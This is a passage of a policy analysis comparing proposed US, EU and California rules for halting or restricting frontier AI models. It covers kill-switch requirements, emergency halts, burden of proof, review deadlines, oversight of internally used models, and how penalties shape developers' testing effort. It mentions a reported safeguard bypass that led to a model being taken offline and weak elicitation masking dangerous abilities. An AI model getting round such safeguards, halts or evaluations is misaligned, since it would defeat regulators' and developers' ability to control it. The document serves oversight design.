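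Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its power to suspend or restrict development is backed by civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, has not formally joined the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan's November version would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

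A regulator would struggle to meet FRONTIER's July test early. A model in training may be weeks from release, and the harm could depend on a criminal who has not yet tried to use it. A court might decide that such a risk was catastrophic but not imminent. MONITOR avoids this problem by requiring approval before launch, but slow reviews would also delay harmless models.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, in effect banning fully automated AI research.

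Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. That is longer than the 16 months between Anthropic's first precautionary safeguards for biological weapons, in May 2025, and OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyberattack. Until the standards existed, the secretary would be issuing emergency orders with little basis for assessing a model, much as the department did in June 2026.

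A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems, including by cutting off users. This requirement would be useful under any of the three bills, because an order to stop achieves little if the company has no way to carry it out.

### Which risk level the law should use

A law can base duties on a model's risk level before safeguards, after safeguards, or both. The level before safeguards is the better trigger for early duties, such as notifying the regulator, securing the weights and giving outside testers access. That level alone should not be grounds for banning a release, because safeguards could then never make the model legal to release.

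The risk level after safeguards is the better basis for permission to release, but the regulator has to approve a particular deployment. The permission should lapse if the developer later opens the model to many more users, removes a filter or publishes the weights. The EU Code comes closest to this, since it defines tiers by capability and counts safeguards when deciding whether risk is acceptable. The US approach in 2026 was less consistent. The executive order classifies models by capability, while the action against Fable followed a failure of its safeguards.

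### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a model could seriously help a novice build a weapon at 20%. The model can be released if the regulator must show that the danger is more likely than not, but not if the developer must show that the chance is below 1%. The two rules give opposite results whenever the estimated chance is between 1% and 50%.

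Many real cases fall in that range, probably including Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, whose developers added safeguards only as a precaution. A regulator with the burden of proof would probably have lost on both models.

Putting most of the burden of proof on the developer is practical because it has the model, the test records and the staff who understand them. But a regulator that could always demand more evidence could delay a model forever without giving a reason. One solution is to require more proof from the regulator for a longer halt. For example, it could impose a two-week hold on reasonable suspicion but would need test results and written reasons to extend it to three months.

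### Deadlines and appeals

A review before release needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval protects developers from an understaffed regulator but encourages them to submit incomplete evidence and wait. Automatic refusal lets the regulator block a model by doing nothing. A compromise would allow release to vetted users when the deadline passes but delay public release until the regulator decides.

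The agency also needs enough staff. If it can review two models at a time and each review takes a month, it can finish 24 a year. If developers submit 36 a year, the backlog will grow by 12 every year and the agency will eventually miss any deadline set for its reviews. Exempting minor updates would help, but the agency would then need a way to check that the updates developers call minor really are.

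An appeal against a halt is useful only if it is fast. The lawsuit over Fable began 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the order a week later, so a normal court timetable would have been far too slow. An emergency halt could expire after 14 days unless the regulator gives reasons and a judge agrees to extend it. If the evidence is classified or would help attackers, the judge can examine it in private.

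The EU gives developers a right to be heard before most decisions to restrict a model and lets them challenge the Commission in court. For the United States, the Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. It worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons. Published criteria would make such favoritism easier to detect and show developers what they had to fix.

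### Models used only inside the company

A law that applies only after public release would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The EU Code covers development and internal use, but the AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, so it might not cover a model that its developer never offered there.

California covers internal use directly. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a large developer sends the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Under a three-month schedule, a company could start using a dangerous model internally the day after submitting a summary and tell nobody outside for almost 13 weeks. CalMatters notes that the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects security details, but it also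 means that only officials can notice a gap in the reporting.

Requiring approval for every internal use would be impractical because developers constantly create and discard experimental versions. A better trigger would be when a model crosses a capability threshold or gains broad access to the company's systems. The developer could then notify the regulator within a few days and continue under agreed security controls.

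### The incentive to test less

When a test result showing high risk can stop a product, the developer has a financial reason to test less thoroughly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. If the ability is present, a quick test would detect it half the time and a thorough test 90% of the time, and detection leads to a hold that costs $300 million. The thorough test raises the chance of a hold from 10% to 18%, which adds $24 million to the company's expected costs, excluding the price of the test itself.

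A penalty for missing the danger can offset this, but only if it is large. If a missed ability comes to light a quarter of the time, the thorough test reduces the chance of a penalty by two percentage points, so the penalty would have to be about $1.2 billion to offset the extra $24 million. California's $1 million penalty is far too low. The EU's penalty of 3% of annual revenue would reach that amount only for a company with revenue of at least about $40 billion. The calculation leaves out a company's concern for the public and its fear of lawsuits, which also favour careful testing, but a regulator should not rely on them alone.

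The wording of a law can add to the problem. California asks for summaries of any internal risk assessments a company makes, so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. The company has to describe in its framework how it assesses those risks, and it has to follow the framework, but it can commit to very little there. The action against Fable created a related incentive. If one reported bypass can take a model offline, a company may discourage outsiders from looking for bypasses, or researchers may hesitate to report them.

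A regulator can reverse the incentive by treating a model as high risk until tests show otherwise, and by classifying it on a cautious upper estimate of its ability. Suppose the law sets the limit at a 5% success rate on some dangerous task. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level, so the model stays in the higher class. If it fails all of 60 attempts, the upper estimate falls to just under 5%, so more testing helps a developer whose model really is safe.

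However, repeating a test cannot make up for weak elicitation, because a badly prompted model may fail in all 60 attempts as easily as in 20. The law would therefore also need to set minimum standards for the tools, prompts and computing power used in testing, and to require outside testers whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss alone. It could exempt companies from penalties for finding a dangerous result if they report it promptly, while keeping the hold on deployment until the safeguards are ready.
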